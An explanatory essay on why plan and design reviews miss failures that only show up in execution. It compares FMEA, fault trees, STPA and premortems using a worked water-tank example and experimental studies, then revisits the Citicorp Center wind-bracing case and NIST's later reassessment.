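# Why reviews of plans and designs miss failures that appear only in execution

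## How plans and designs are reviewed before they are carried out

Reviewers examine a plan or design before anyone carries it out, and can approve it, reject it or ask for changes. Engineers review drawings, military staffs review operations, and companies review projects and software, mostly because correcting a mistake on paper costs far less than correcting it later. Some failures still appear only when people build, deploy or use the thing. The flaw may have been impossible to see on paper, the reviewers may have overlooked it, or the step that failed may never have been reviewed. Accounts of disasters often fail to distinguish these causes, though they call for different remedies.

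A reviewer reading a plan can check whether the calculations are right, the parts fit together, the design meets its requirements, and it repeats a mistake from an earlier project. All of these checks compare one description with another. But a plan also depends on assumptions about the world, such as how fast a pump will run, how cold the yard will get, or what an operator will do at three in the morning. A reviewer can notice such an assumption and still be unable to tell whether it is true, and assumptions the designer made without noticing don't appear in the plan.

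### Design review

A design review is a formal examination of a design or plan on paper, ending in approval, rejection or required changes. NASA has unusually detailed rules for these reviews. *NPR 7123.1D*, its systems engineering requirements, requires a project to pass a preliminary design review before detailed design begins and a critical design review before full-scale fabrication. The project's engineers and the chair of the review board first agree on an agenda and success criteria. The engineers then submit a package of documents, which at the critical review includes build specifications, interface documents, test plans, costs, safety analyses, and a list of every single-point failure (one that can bring the system down by itself) with the reasons for accepting it.

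Reviewers file discrepancies and requests for action, and the board judges the design against the review's criteria (twenty for the critical review). The review closes when the parties agree on what to do about each discrepancy, the board has reported, and the deciding official signs a memo. Approval can go ahead with items still open if there is a timely plan to close them. The approved documents become a baseline, so any later change to them also needs formal approval.

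The first criterion at NASA's critical review is that the design "is expected to meet the requirements with adequate margins", which is a forecast. It is based partly on physical evidence, since NASA also wants tests of material properties finished by this stage, along with test units or simulations. But reviewers still judge the design against the list of requirements, and a design that meets them all can fail because the list left out something it needed to do.

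### Failure mode and effects analysis

One of the oldest methods for producing the safety analyses in such a package is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model* (Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a US military procedure of 1949. A failure mode is a specific way in which a part, a step or a whole system can fail to do what it should. A team doing an FMEA first sets the scope and the system's boundaries, then divides the system into parts or steps and writes down what each should do. For each one, the team lists in a table the failure modes, their local and final effects, their causes and any existing safeguards, along with how serious, likely and detectable each failure is.

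Each failure mode gets three scores, usually from 1 to 10, and their product is the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The detection scale runs backwards: 10 means that the failure is hardest to notice in time.

An invented tank shows how this goes. It holds 1,000 litres. A pump fills it at 400 litres a minute, a sensor reports the level, and a controller starts the pump when the reported level falls to 400 litres and stops it at 900. Three rows of the table might look like this:

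| Part | Failure mode | Final effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Sticks at a low reading | Pump keeps running, tank overflows | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |
| Controller | Output relay welds shut | Pump cannot stop, tank overflows | 8 | 2 | 6 | 96 |
| Pump | Does not start | Tank runs empty | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

The team starts with the stuck sensor. The team might add a float switch that cuts the pump's power at 970 litres whatever the controller does, and then score the row again. Perreault and colleagues explain that the severity score normally stays the same because it assumes the failure happens.

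Perreault and colleagues point out that the number only ranks the rows, so 224 does not mean 5.6 times as bad as 40. A failure with the worst possible severity, rated 10 × 2 × 2, would also score 40 and rank level with a pump that does not start. According to standards, the team should do the analysis early, while changes are cheap, but it cannot identify physical causes until the detailed design exists or properly rescore a fix until the first tests.

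Now suppose that nothing breaks. Because incoming water makes waves, the sensor reports the average level over the past 60 seconds, as its data sheet states. The pump adds 400 litres a minute, and filling starts at 400 litres, so the water reaches the rim at 1,000 litres after 90 seconds. During the last minute the level rose from 600 litres to 1,000, so the sensor reports 800. The controller stops the pump only when the reading reaches 900, so the pump keeps running, and without the float switch the tank would overflow. If the pump added only 100 litres a minute, the reading would trail the true level by 50 litres, and the pump would stop at 950.

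This is an interaction failure, in which parts that each work as specified combine badly. It appears in no row because a failure mode is a way for a part to violate its stated function, and no part does so here. A sharper team might have written the sensor's function as "report the true level to within 50 litres during filling", and the lag would then have counted as a failure mode. But to write that, someone has to think about the pump's speed while completing the sensor's row.

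### Fault trees and the number of combinations

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) sets out eight steps. The analyst defines the objective, the unwanted event (the "top event"), the scope, the level of detail and the ground rules, then builds the tree, evaluates it and interprets the result. The analyst needs a schematic of the system and, to calculate a probability, failure rates for its parts. The tree is built in small steps: the analyst identifies only the immediate causes of an event, then the immediate causes of those. An OR gate joins causes when any one is enough to produce the event, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur.

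For the tank, the top event is an overflow. It happens if the pump runs while the tank is full AND the float switch fails to cut the power. The pump runs while the tank is full if the relay has welded shut OR the sensor reads low. The analyst can then read off the minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of basic events that suffice for the top event. Here there are two: a stuck sensor with a dead switch, and a welded relay with a dead switch. The usual estimate adds up their probabilities. If in a given year the sensor sticks with probability 0.01, the relay welds with probability 0.001 and the switch fails with probability 0.01, the sum is

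0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00011

or about one overflow in 9,000 years. The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent, which they are not if the same sludge fouls both the sensor and the switch.

The averaging sensor causes a larger error in the estimate. It lets the water rise past the stop point on every fill, so only the float switch prevents an overflow. The real probability of an overflow is therefore the switch's own failure probability of 0.01, about ninety times the calculated figure. A fault tree can include this cause. NASA uses "fault" more broadly than "failure", so that it covers a relay that closes properly but at the wrong time because of something upstream. "Sensor reads low" can likewise include a working sensor that reads late, and an analyst who asked why the reading might be low could identify this cause. But the analyst might not ask. NASA states that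 a tree contains only the faults its analyst considers realistic, and that it is a snapshot of one configuration at one time.

An FMEA treats single faults, and reviewing combinations of faults one by one takes far more work. A system of 100 parts requires 100 single-part analyses, but it has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. At ten minutes per triple, one analyst would need more than thirteen working years. If each part can fail in three ways, the number of triples rises to about 4.4 million. NASA describes a double failure matrix, a grid that pairs every single failure with every other, and works through an example with four valves that can each stick open or closed. The grid becomes unmanageable beyond small systems, and software raises that limit without removing it.

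Fault trees avoid most of this arithmetic because they begin with the outcome. According to NASA, analysts drew only three trees for the Minuteman missile, one for each kind of unintended launch or ignition they wanted to rule out. But fault trees cover only the outcomes that analysts name. All of these counts also include only broken parts, so a complete list of triple failures would omit the overflow with the averaging sensor, which involved three parts that were all working.

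### Looking for unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. The method looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that analyzing a system part by part works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together and have no feedback loops, and that systems full of software no longer meet those conditions.

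The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, here a level above the rim. The next step is a diagram of who or what controls what, and with what feedback: the controller commands the pump, and the sensor returns the level. Then the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it can be unsafe:

- the controller does not give it
- the controller gives it when it should not
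- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or lasts too long

"The controller sends the stop command after the water has passed the rim" belongs under lateness. The last step is to find out how that could happen, and a late sensor reading is one of the more obvious possible causes. Reviewers can find this lag by examining the command, without having to assume that a part is broken.

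The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Thomas (2024) describes the loss as a control loop in *STPA Introduction*. The landing legs vibrated as they unfolded, and their sensors sent a touchdown signal. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Leveson and Thomas put its height at about 40 metres. Engineers expected the false signals from the legs, but the software requirements did not mention them, so a reviewer who checked the software against its requirements would have found nothing wrong.

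STPA can start early because it needs only a rough diagram of control. Its developers report that it has found more than the older methods in every comparison, though their involvement is a reason for some caution. Leveson and Thomas also call the list of four types of unsafe command provably complete, but the analyst still has to supply the contexts and reasons. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for the last step, partly so that reviewers can find the gaps in it. The diagram also typically leaves out physical facts, such as two parts being close enough for a fire to spread between them.

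### The premortem

FMEA, fault trees and STPA all work from a description of the system. A premortem draws on the doubts that people in the room have kept to themselves, by asking a team to imagine that its plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). In his version, the team first hears a briefing on the plan, and the leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally leave out as impolitic. Then each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they go round until the list is complete. Afterwards the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

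One of Klein's examples concerns software for planners of military air campaigns. A team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting wrote during the exercise that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team had the knowledge to find and fix the problem, but it had not come up in the ordinary meeting. A technician who had once fitted that slow sensor to a fast pump could likewise point out the problem with the tank. If nobody in the room has that experience, the participants have much less to draw on. Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on the technique thin.

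### Four sources of failure

Without its float switch, the tank can overflow or run dry for four kinds of reasons that someone reading the drawings might miss. One is an interaction between parts, such as the fast pump and the slow sensor. Reviewers could in principle have found that failure on paper, because the data sheets contained every number they needed.

Another heading is operating conditions, which are the loads, durations, environments and inputs under which a system runs, whether or not its designers assumed them. For example, if a tank is designed for a heated room and the customer puts it in a yard, its sensor may freeze in January. Leveson and Thomas describe a real case from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off,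 so the device disabled them, and the service stopped until tow trucks had cleared the decks. Leveson and Thomas rightly present this as an interaction between car and ship, but it was also an operating condition that the people who chose the device had apparently not anticipated. Real accidents often fit more than one heading in this way.

Unanticipated use comes from the people who operate the system. For example, an operator who wants more water in reserve raises the stop point from 900 litres to 980, and then even the slow pump overfills the tank. Some of this is foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the designer did not intend but could reasonably expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as someone changing a setting on the front panel.

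Finally, what people carry out can differ from what the reviewers read. Suppose the drawings showed the pump that moves 100 litres a minute. The reviewers worked out the lag, saw that the pump would stop at 950 litres, and approved the design. The supplier had none in stock, so the installer fitted the 400-litre model. The same water ends up on the floor, even though the reviewers were right about the design they read. NASA's baselines are meant to prevent this by sending every change back for approval, but that works only if someone reports the change. If nobody does, someone has to inspect the pump itself to find the substitution, because the drawings don't show it.

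## What experiments show about FMEA and premortems

An FMEA contains only the failures its team thinks of, so two teams could fill in different tables for the same tank. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams at large teaching hospitals in the same National Health Service trust in England. In 2009 each team did an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics whose blood levels staff have to monitor. Neither team started from the other's work, and both described the process in five major steps, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it.

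### Two lists of fifty failures

Each team listed 50 failures, and only 17 of them appeared on both lists. The scores also differed so much that the teams ranked their failures in different orders. A hospital would have spent its money on different problems depending on which team's table it used.

A method from wildlife biology gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. To count the fish in a pond, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later takes a second catch. If a third of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. Here 17 of one team's 50 failures, or 34%, were also on the other team's list, which suggests that a team found about 34% of what there was to find. The estimated total is

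50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

Together the teams found 83 different failures (50 + 50 − 17), which would leave about 64 that neither had listed. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total number of failures between about 100 and 185.

The estimate assumes that all failures are equally easy to find, which they surely aren't. Suppose the process has 60 conspicuous failures, which a team has a 50% chance of listing, and 200 obscure ones, which it has a 10% chance of listing. An average team would list 50 failures, 30 conspicuous and 20 obscure. Two teams would have 17 in common, 15 conspicuous and 2 obscure. These numbers match the hospital figures, but the true total in this example is 260. The estimate is too low because the overlap consists mostly of conspicuous failures. Two teams from one trust probably also share some blind spots, which lowers the estimate further.

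Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Someone has to decide whether "blood sample taken late" and "level measured at the wrong time" are the same failure. If five real matches went unnoticed, the true overlap was 22 and the estimate falls to 114. What counts as one failure is partly a matter of judgment, so 147 is not a reliable figure. The evidence that the lists were incomplete is stronger. Even with a true overlap of 30, the teams would have found 70 of an estimated 83 failures.

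### Checking the lists against incidents

Shebl and colleagues also compared the lists with the trust's incident reports. They found 52 reports about the two drugs from January 2006 to January 2009, of which 22 fell within the scope of the FMEAs. Thirteen of the 22 involved types of failure that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven involved omitted doses and two involved drug charts that gave the wrong route for the medication. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often.

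The teams had understood the process. One of the researchers followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks and saw the same main steps that the teams had drawn. An omitted dose is also about the most obvious way "give the antibiotic" can go wrong, so the teams could have found this flaw in their review but missed it. STPA's question about a command that nobody gives might have prompted someone to write it down. One of three senior doctors who later commented on the tables noticed other gaps, including missing allergy checks and a missing record of the patient's weight.

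The 22 incidents are a small sample and may not be representative. In a comparison that Shebl and colleagues cite, reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that a systematic review of patients' records found. Omitted doses may dominate the reports partly because they are easy to notice afterwards. The incidents had also happened before the teams met, so comparing them with the teams' lists shows whether the teams identified known kinds of problems, which ought to be easier than predicting new ones.

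The teams expected most of the failures on their lists to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected a recurrence about once a year. Because incidents are under-reported, the teams may have been closer to the truth. They also gave much higher severity scores, perhaps because they imagined the worst outcome of each failure, whereas the staff who filed reports had seen what happened to the patient.

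### What multiplying the scores does

The teams ranked failures by risk priority number, which is the product of scores for severity, occurrence and detection. Suppose two failures are both hard to detect. One that does little harm but happens every month could score 3 × 8 × 8, and one that causes a major injury but happens rarely could score 8 × 3 × 8. Both products are 192, so the two failures rank equally.

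If each failure becomes one point more severe, the frequent, minor failure's score rises by 64 points to 256, while the rare, major failure's score rises by only 24 points to 216. The minor harm now ranks above the major injury.

This happens because the scores are ordinal, meaning that they give only an order, and the steps between them can be uneven. On the hospital teams' occurrence scale, 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant once a month, and 9 meant once every three or four days. Moving from 5 to 8 therefore meant a sixfold increase in frequency, while moving from 8 to 9 meant roughly a ninefold increase but raised the product by only an eighth.

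Shebl and colleagues draw on an analysis by Bowles, who counted the possible products of the scores and found that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. The products 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of scores. Bowles also argues that comparing two products requires saying what a reduction in severity is worth in terms of the other scales. In a hospital, that means deciding how many minor harms weigh as much as one major injury, and a team that multiplies the scores accepts an answer without having discussed it.

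Shebl and colleagues still see value in having people from different professions talk through a process. They are much less keen on calculating risk priority numbers, and warn that a team can end up working to lower the number instead of protecting patients.

### STPA and FMEA on the same systems

Another method might find more of what FMEA teams leave out. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. For each method, the groups had two hours of training and two hours to apply it, and then agreed on a list of safety requirements for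 the software.

| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 |
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 |

STPA produced 36% more requirements than FMEA but took longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute of work. That difference is small given that the participants were students new to the work, and it comes from only nine lists, one for each pairing of method and system.

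The experiment measured the groups' output rather than accidents prevented. The three shares of requirements add up to exactly 1, so the total was apparently the sum of the three lists, and a group could raise its share by listing trivial requirements. The figures for types are less open to this, because ten requirements of the same type count once. But the researchers took their types partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may favour STPA.

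Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues analysed an aircraft's wheel brakes with STPA and compared the result with the standard aerospace safety process, which includes both FMEA and fault trees. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. One would expect STPA to do better in these areas, because it can find hazards that don't involve a broken part. But this is one of the STPA developers' own comparisons, and the additional hazards would not necessarily have led to failures.

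### Premortems and the number of reasons

Experimenters have judged premortems by how many reasons for failure people list, how much confidence they keep in the plan, and whether they identify failures that actually occur. The first two can change without any improvement in the third, because the extra reasons may be padding and people can lose confidence in a good plan.

The best-known figure comes from a 1989 experiment in which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain a possible future event. Those who imagined that it had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than those who considered that it might happen. In the article that made the premortem popular, Klein described this result as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". The experiment does not support the word "correctly" because, as Collins points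 out, the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of companies that run sites for the US Department of Energy, repeated the stronger version when it recommended premortems to its members in 2017. Its position paper, *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, cites Klein's article for the claim that premortems increase the ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

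The paper also includes its own records from 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. Participants identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, and a session took about three hours. On projects that later compiled a formal risk register, 313 of the 425 registered risks (74%) came from the premortem. The rest came from later reviews that went through the project activity by activity.

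That result is less impressive than it sounds because the premortems came first and so got credit for every obvious risk. No comparison group started with another method. EFCOG also found that the risks added later included about the same proportion of serious ones as those the premortems found. If so, the premortems missed roughly a quarter of both the serious and the minor risks on the final registers. The paper does not compare the registers with what later went wrong on the projects.

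Two experiments at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with an exercise in which people think about the worst case. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two exercises produced no significant difference in the number of reasons for failure or solutions. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. Whether it does so may therefore depend on the plan or on how well people know it. In both experiments, the two exercises led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team with a few hours to spare could reasonably try both.

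### Premortems and confidence

The effect on confidence is more consistent. Collins describes an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) that compared five conditions, in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, lowered confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

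A later experiment got a similar result with a different plan. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university giving them five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. One group did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed completely, another imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the premortem group. In a second experiment with 43 students, the loss of confidence did not differ significantly between people who did the premortem alone and those who did it in a group, though Keysor and colleagues had expected groups to lose more.

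Both experiments recorded opinions about a plan on paper. People tend to be overconfident about their plans, so a drop in confidence is probably an improvement on average. But a premortem that lowered confidence equally in good and bad plans would produce the same result. Showing that premortems improve judgement would require a larger drop in confidence for plans that later fail than for plans that succeed.

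Lower confidence also helps little if people then carry on as before. *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. The participants made predictions about basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad result and gave reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were given no imagination exercise.

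The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people in the premortem groups more often blamed their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were also no more likely to try to improve their results by, for example, doing research or revising a prediction. The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, which is very different from a team examining a shared project. Luck does decide many sports predictions, so not all of these explanations were excuses. Still, a project team that blames its imagined failure on a bad economy has not learned much about its plan.

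A different exercise also produced a null result on confidence. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure before a real exam. The effect on the students' judgements depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on their content. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, tried and failed to replicate the finding that listing reasons for doing poorly makes students less overconfident and more realistic in their planning. The students listed ways they might fail without first imagining that they had failed, so this does not refute the premortem experiments. But it weakens the more general idea that thinking about failure reliably corrects overconfidence.

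### Premortems and real failures

The closest thing to a test against real failures is a study by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), described by Collins, that used a past weapon upgrade. The study put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six. Some teams were trained in brainstorming and others in the premortem. Each team received a plan for adding a proximity fuse, which sets off the charge near a target, to a torpedo that previously had only a contact fuse. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

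A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as high quality only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams produced significantly more of these risks and made better changes to the plan. They were also better at naming risks that the historical project's planners had missed and that later struck the project. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, calls these black swans, meaning unprecedented, hard to predict and potentially catastrophic risks.

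If a team can name such a risk in under an hour from a written plan, though, it was possible to foresee. The original planners had overlooked something that other engineers could find on paper, and the premortem seems to have helped those engineers find it. The experiment is limited, because its 101 participants could have formed at most 25 teams, split between the two techniques, and all the teams worked on the same case. The panel also had to decide when a team's wording was close enough to the real event to count. Blind scoring stops the judges from favouring one technique, but they still knew what had happened, which can make a vague warning look prescient.

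In another experiment, people carried out the plans they had reviewed. About fifty army cadets worked in teams through six timed field exercises. They used a short version of the premortem in half of the exercises and their usual way of evaluating plans in the other half. *Premortem light*, a summary of the experiment, reports that with the premortem the cadets made better plans, made significantly fewer errors and got stuck on one idea less often. The exercises took no longer overall. The same teams used both approaches, so differences in ability between teams cannot easily explain the result. But the exercises were short, and the cadets could see most of what they faced. A fault that takes months to develop, or that needs some unusual condition, would not have had a chance to appear.

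The cadets may also have benefited from a more structured discussion, whether or not they imagined a failure. Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, tested a discussion that concentrates on success. They had 119 teams of three solve as many puzzles as possible in a fixed time. Before starting, some teams discussed what they expected, what result they wanted, what could help or hinder them, and what they would do. The researchers report that this showed promise for improving performance and communication. The other teams had no such discussion, so the benefit could have come from almost any organised talk beforehand. An experiment to isolate the effect of imagining failure would need to give two groups equally structured discussions, ask only one to assume that its plan had failed, and then have both carry out their plans.

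## Citicorp Center: a flaw found after construction, and later disputed

In the summer of 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier concluded that a storm could blow over a Manhattan skyscraper he had designed, which had been finished the year before. Its owner, the bank Citicorp, had welders strengthen it in secret. Since 1995 engineering schools have taught this as a case of a grave flaw that nobody caught in the plans. But in 2019 researchers at a US government institute argued that the diagonal winds LeMessurier feared put less strain on such a building than the winds he had designed for.

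### The structure and the building code

A church owned one corner of the site and sold it on condition that the bank build a new church there, with none of the tower's columns passing through it. LeMessurier therefore stood the 59-storey tower on a central core and four legs, each 35 metres high and placed at the middle of a side. The corners extend 22 metres beyond the legs. Behind the façade, 48 diagonal braces in six tiers of eight form chevrons, which carry loads from the corners to the middle of each side and down to the legs.

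The steel frame was unusually light, so the tower would sway. To steady it, LeMessurier put a tuned mass damper near the top. The damper was a 400-ton block of concrete on a film of oil, and its inertia worked against the building's motion. He meant it for the tenants' comfort, and it needed electricity to run.

New York's building code required engineers to check only winds blowing straight at a building's face. Those winds are the worst case for a conventional tower with columns at its corners. Kremer, in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, points out that until late 1968 the code had required frames to resist wind "from any direction", and one engineer he consulted thought the requirement was still implicit. Two senior members of LeMessurier's firm also told Kremer that engineers of tall buildings routinely considered diagonal winds. One of them, Robert McNamara, said that LeMessurier had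 studied diagonal winds early on and decided that a frame strong enough for face winds would withstand them too. LeMessurier said that he had not examined diagonal winds until the tower was occupied.

### How 40% became 160%

In June 1978 he calculated that a wind striking a corner removed nearly all the wind force from half the braces in each tier and raised it by 40% in the other half. Geometry gives the same result. With the legs in the middle of the sides, a wind on one face loads all eight braces in a tier. A corner wind of the same strength is equivalent to two face winds at once, each with 0.71 times the force. Their effects cancel in half the braces and add up in the rest to 1.41 times the load from a wind on one face.

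The braces themselves had steel to spare, but the joints between their sections were weaker. Wind tries to pull a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, so the joint has to resist only the difference. According to Morgenstern (1995), in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, the article that made the case public, a 40% increase in the wind's pull became a 160% increase at the bolts. The two percentages fit together if the weight cancels three quarters of the pull from a face wind:

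face wind: 100 − 75 = 25

corner wind: 140 − 75 = 65

The corner wind raises the pull on the joint from 100 units to 140, while the weight still cancels 75. The net pull therefore rises from 25 units to 65, an increase of 160%. The percentage increase is larger when the weight cancels more of the wind's pull. If the weight cancelled 90 units, the same corner wind would raise the net pull from 10 to 50, an increase of 400%.

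LeMessurier then found a second problem. As Vardaro (2016), in *LeMessurier Stands Tall*, explains, the steel industry's specification let engineers subtract only three quarters of the weight when they designed joints in columns. LeMessurier's team had classed the braces as parts of a truss, which were exempt, and subtracted all of it. If the four bolts actually fitted at each joint were just enough for a net pull of 25, the number required in each case would be:

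| Wind | All of the weight subtracted | Three quarters subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Face wind, pull of 100 | 25 (4 bolts) | 43.75 (7 bolts) |
| Corner wind, pull of 140 | 65 (11 bolts) | 83.75 (14 bolts) |

Holland reports in *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse* that LeMessurier also arrived at 14 bolts. Vardaro's own example uses slightly different forces and requires eight bolts instead of seven for a face wind.

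### From welds to bolts

The original drawings called for these joints to be full-penetration welds, which make two pieces of steel about as strong as a single piece. Bethlehem Steel, which built the frame, proposed bolts instead and offered the bank a $250,000 credit. LeMessurier's New York office accepted on 1 August 1974. His firm supplied the forces at each joint, Bethlehem designed bolts to carry them, and the engineers reviewed and approved the drawings.

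Each of these decisions looked acceptable by itself. The code required calculations for face winds, and the calculated forces covered them. Welds are often stronger than a building needs, and builders commonly use bolts to save money. The bolts were adequate for the forces Bethlehem had received. But a four-bolt joint leaves very little room for error in the calculated net pull, unlike a full-strength weld. The switch to bolts therefore made the building's safety depend on calculations that had mattered much less when the engineers first made them.

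In the water tank example, an installer fitted a different pump and told nobody. At Citicorp Center, the builder reported the change and the engineers approved it. They checked the bolts against the listed forces, but would have found the problem only by asking whether the list was complete.

It is also unclear who took part in approving the change from welds to bolts. LeMessurier said he learned of the bolts only in May 1978, when a possible bidder on another project objected to the cost of welding. McNamara told Kremer that he had presented the change to LeMessurier at the time, and that the head office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, approved the idea while the New York office approved the details. Michael Greenburg's 2025 book, *The Great Miscalculation*, quotes a member of the partner engineering firm who also holds LeMessurier's firm responsible. A review of the book in the trade magazine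 ENR, *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, suggests that the fragmented way the project was run may be as much to blame as the change itself.

### One chance in sixteen

On 26 July 1978 LeMessurier took his figures to Alan Davenport, whose laboratory at the University of Western Ontario had tested a model of the tower during its design. Davenport's team told him the increase could exceed 40% in a real storm, because the building would vibrate. They gave him forces for each structural member, and he worked through them joint by joint. The weakest joint was at the thirtieth floor, and he believed its failure would bring down the whole tower.

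He estimated that with the damper off, the chance of a storm strong enough to do this was one in sixteen in any given year. With the damper running, the chance fell to one in fifty-five. Robertson, an engineer brought in by the insurers' lawyers, refused to count on the damper because its value as a safety device was unproven and a storm could cut its power.

At one in sixteen a year, the chance of at least one such storm in ten years is

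1 − (15/16)^10 ≈ 0.48

LeMessurier later wrote that the tower had been 100% certain to collapse by the end of the century. But his own estimates give a chance of collapse over 22 years of about 76% if the damper never works and 33% if it always does.

### The students and the repairs

Morgenstern writes that a phone call from a male engineering student started these events. Many people later thought the student was Diane Hartley, who wrote her Princeton thesis on the tower. The Online Ethics Center's *William LeMessurier* includes an account of her enquiry and a separate account by Lee DeCarolis, who was then a first-year architecture student in New Jersey.

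Hartley calculated that diagonal winds produced much higher stresses, and asked a junior engineer in the New York office for the firm's own figures. He assured her that the building was safe and promised to send the figures, but they never came. She had also noticed that the calculations she did receive lacked the initials of a second engineer, who would normally have checked them. She never spoke to LeMessurier, but DeCarolis did. DeCarolis passed on his professor's view that the columns were in the wrong place, but knew nothing about diagonal winds or bolts. It is uncertain whether the junior engineer told LeMessurier about Hartley's question. Greenburg concludes that both students had some influence.

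LeMessurier told the bank about the flaw on 2 August. Over the next two months, welders working at night covered more than 200 joints with steel plates five centimetres thick. The bank installed emergency generators for the damper, hired weather forecasters and helped draw up a secret evacuation plan. It said in a press release that there was no danger, and a newspaper strike soon ended most of the questions from reporters. Hurricane Ella headed towards New York on 1 September, before the repairs were finished, but then turned out to sea.

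Kremer criticizes the secrecy because thousands of people in the neighbourhood did not know the risk they faced, and because other engineers learned nothing from the case for almost two decades. The secrecy also meant that few outsiders could check whether LeMessurier was right.

### The NIST reassessment

Four researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, eventually tried. The original wind-tunnel tests were still confidential, so *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) used Tokyo Polytechnic University's tests on a model of a square tower with similar proportions. Sensors at 500 points on the model had recorded the pressure 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds. The researchers applied the readings from 400 of these points to a computer model of a tower with chevron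 braces and legs at the middle of each side, and calculated its response at each of the 30,000 instants in a wind of 44.6 metres per second (100 miles an hour) at roof level.

| Peak value | Face wind | Corner wind |
|---|---|---|
| Overturning moment, the wind's tendency to tip the tower (billion newton-metres) | 6.58 | 4.35 |
| Force in the most heavily loaded leg (million newtons) | 104 | 73.7 |
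| Share of capacity used in the selected chevron braces | 0.72–0.82 | 0.53–0.61 |

The disagreement with LeMessurier is largely over the effect of a face wind. He treated it as a push in one direction. In the Tokyo data, air also breaks away from the building's sides in swirls that rock it sideways, and this sideways effect was larger than the direct one. A face wind, like a corner wind, therefore loads the braces along both axes of the building. At the worst instant for overturning, the two effects were about 6.0 and 2.7, or 8.7 if a brace carries both in full. The same sum for the corner wind never exceeds 6.1.

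Dat Duthinh, one of the four, concluded in the NIST blog post *Blown Away* that a building safe in face winds would also have been safe in corner winds, whether bolted or welded, and that the repairs would have been unnecessary. In an article for Engineers Ireland, he also found it curious that LeMessurier never tried to change a building code that, on LeMessurier's account, was dangerously lax.

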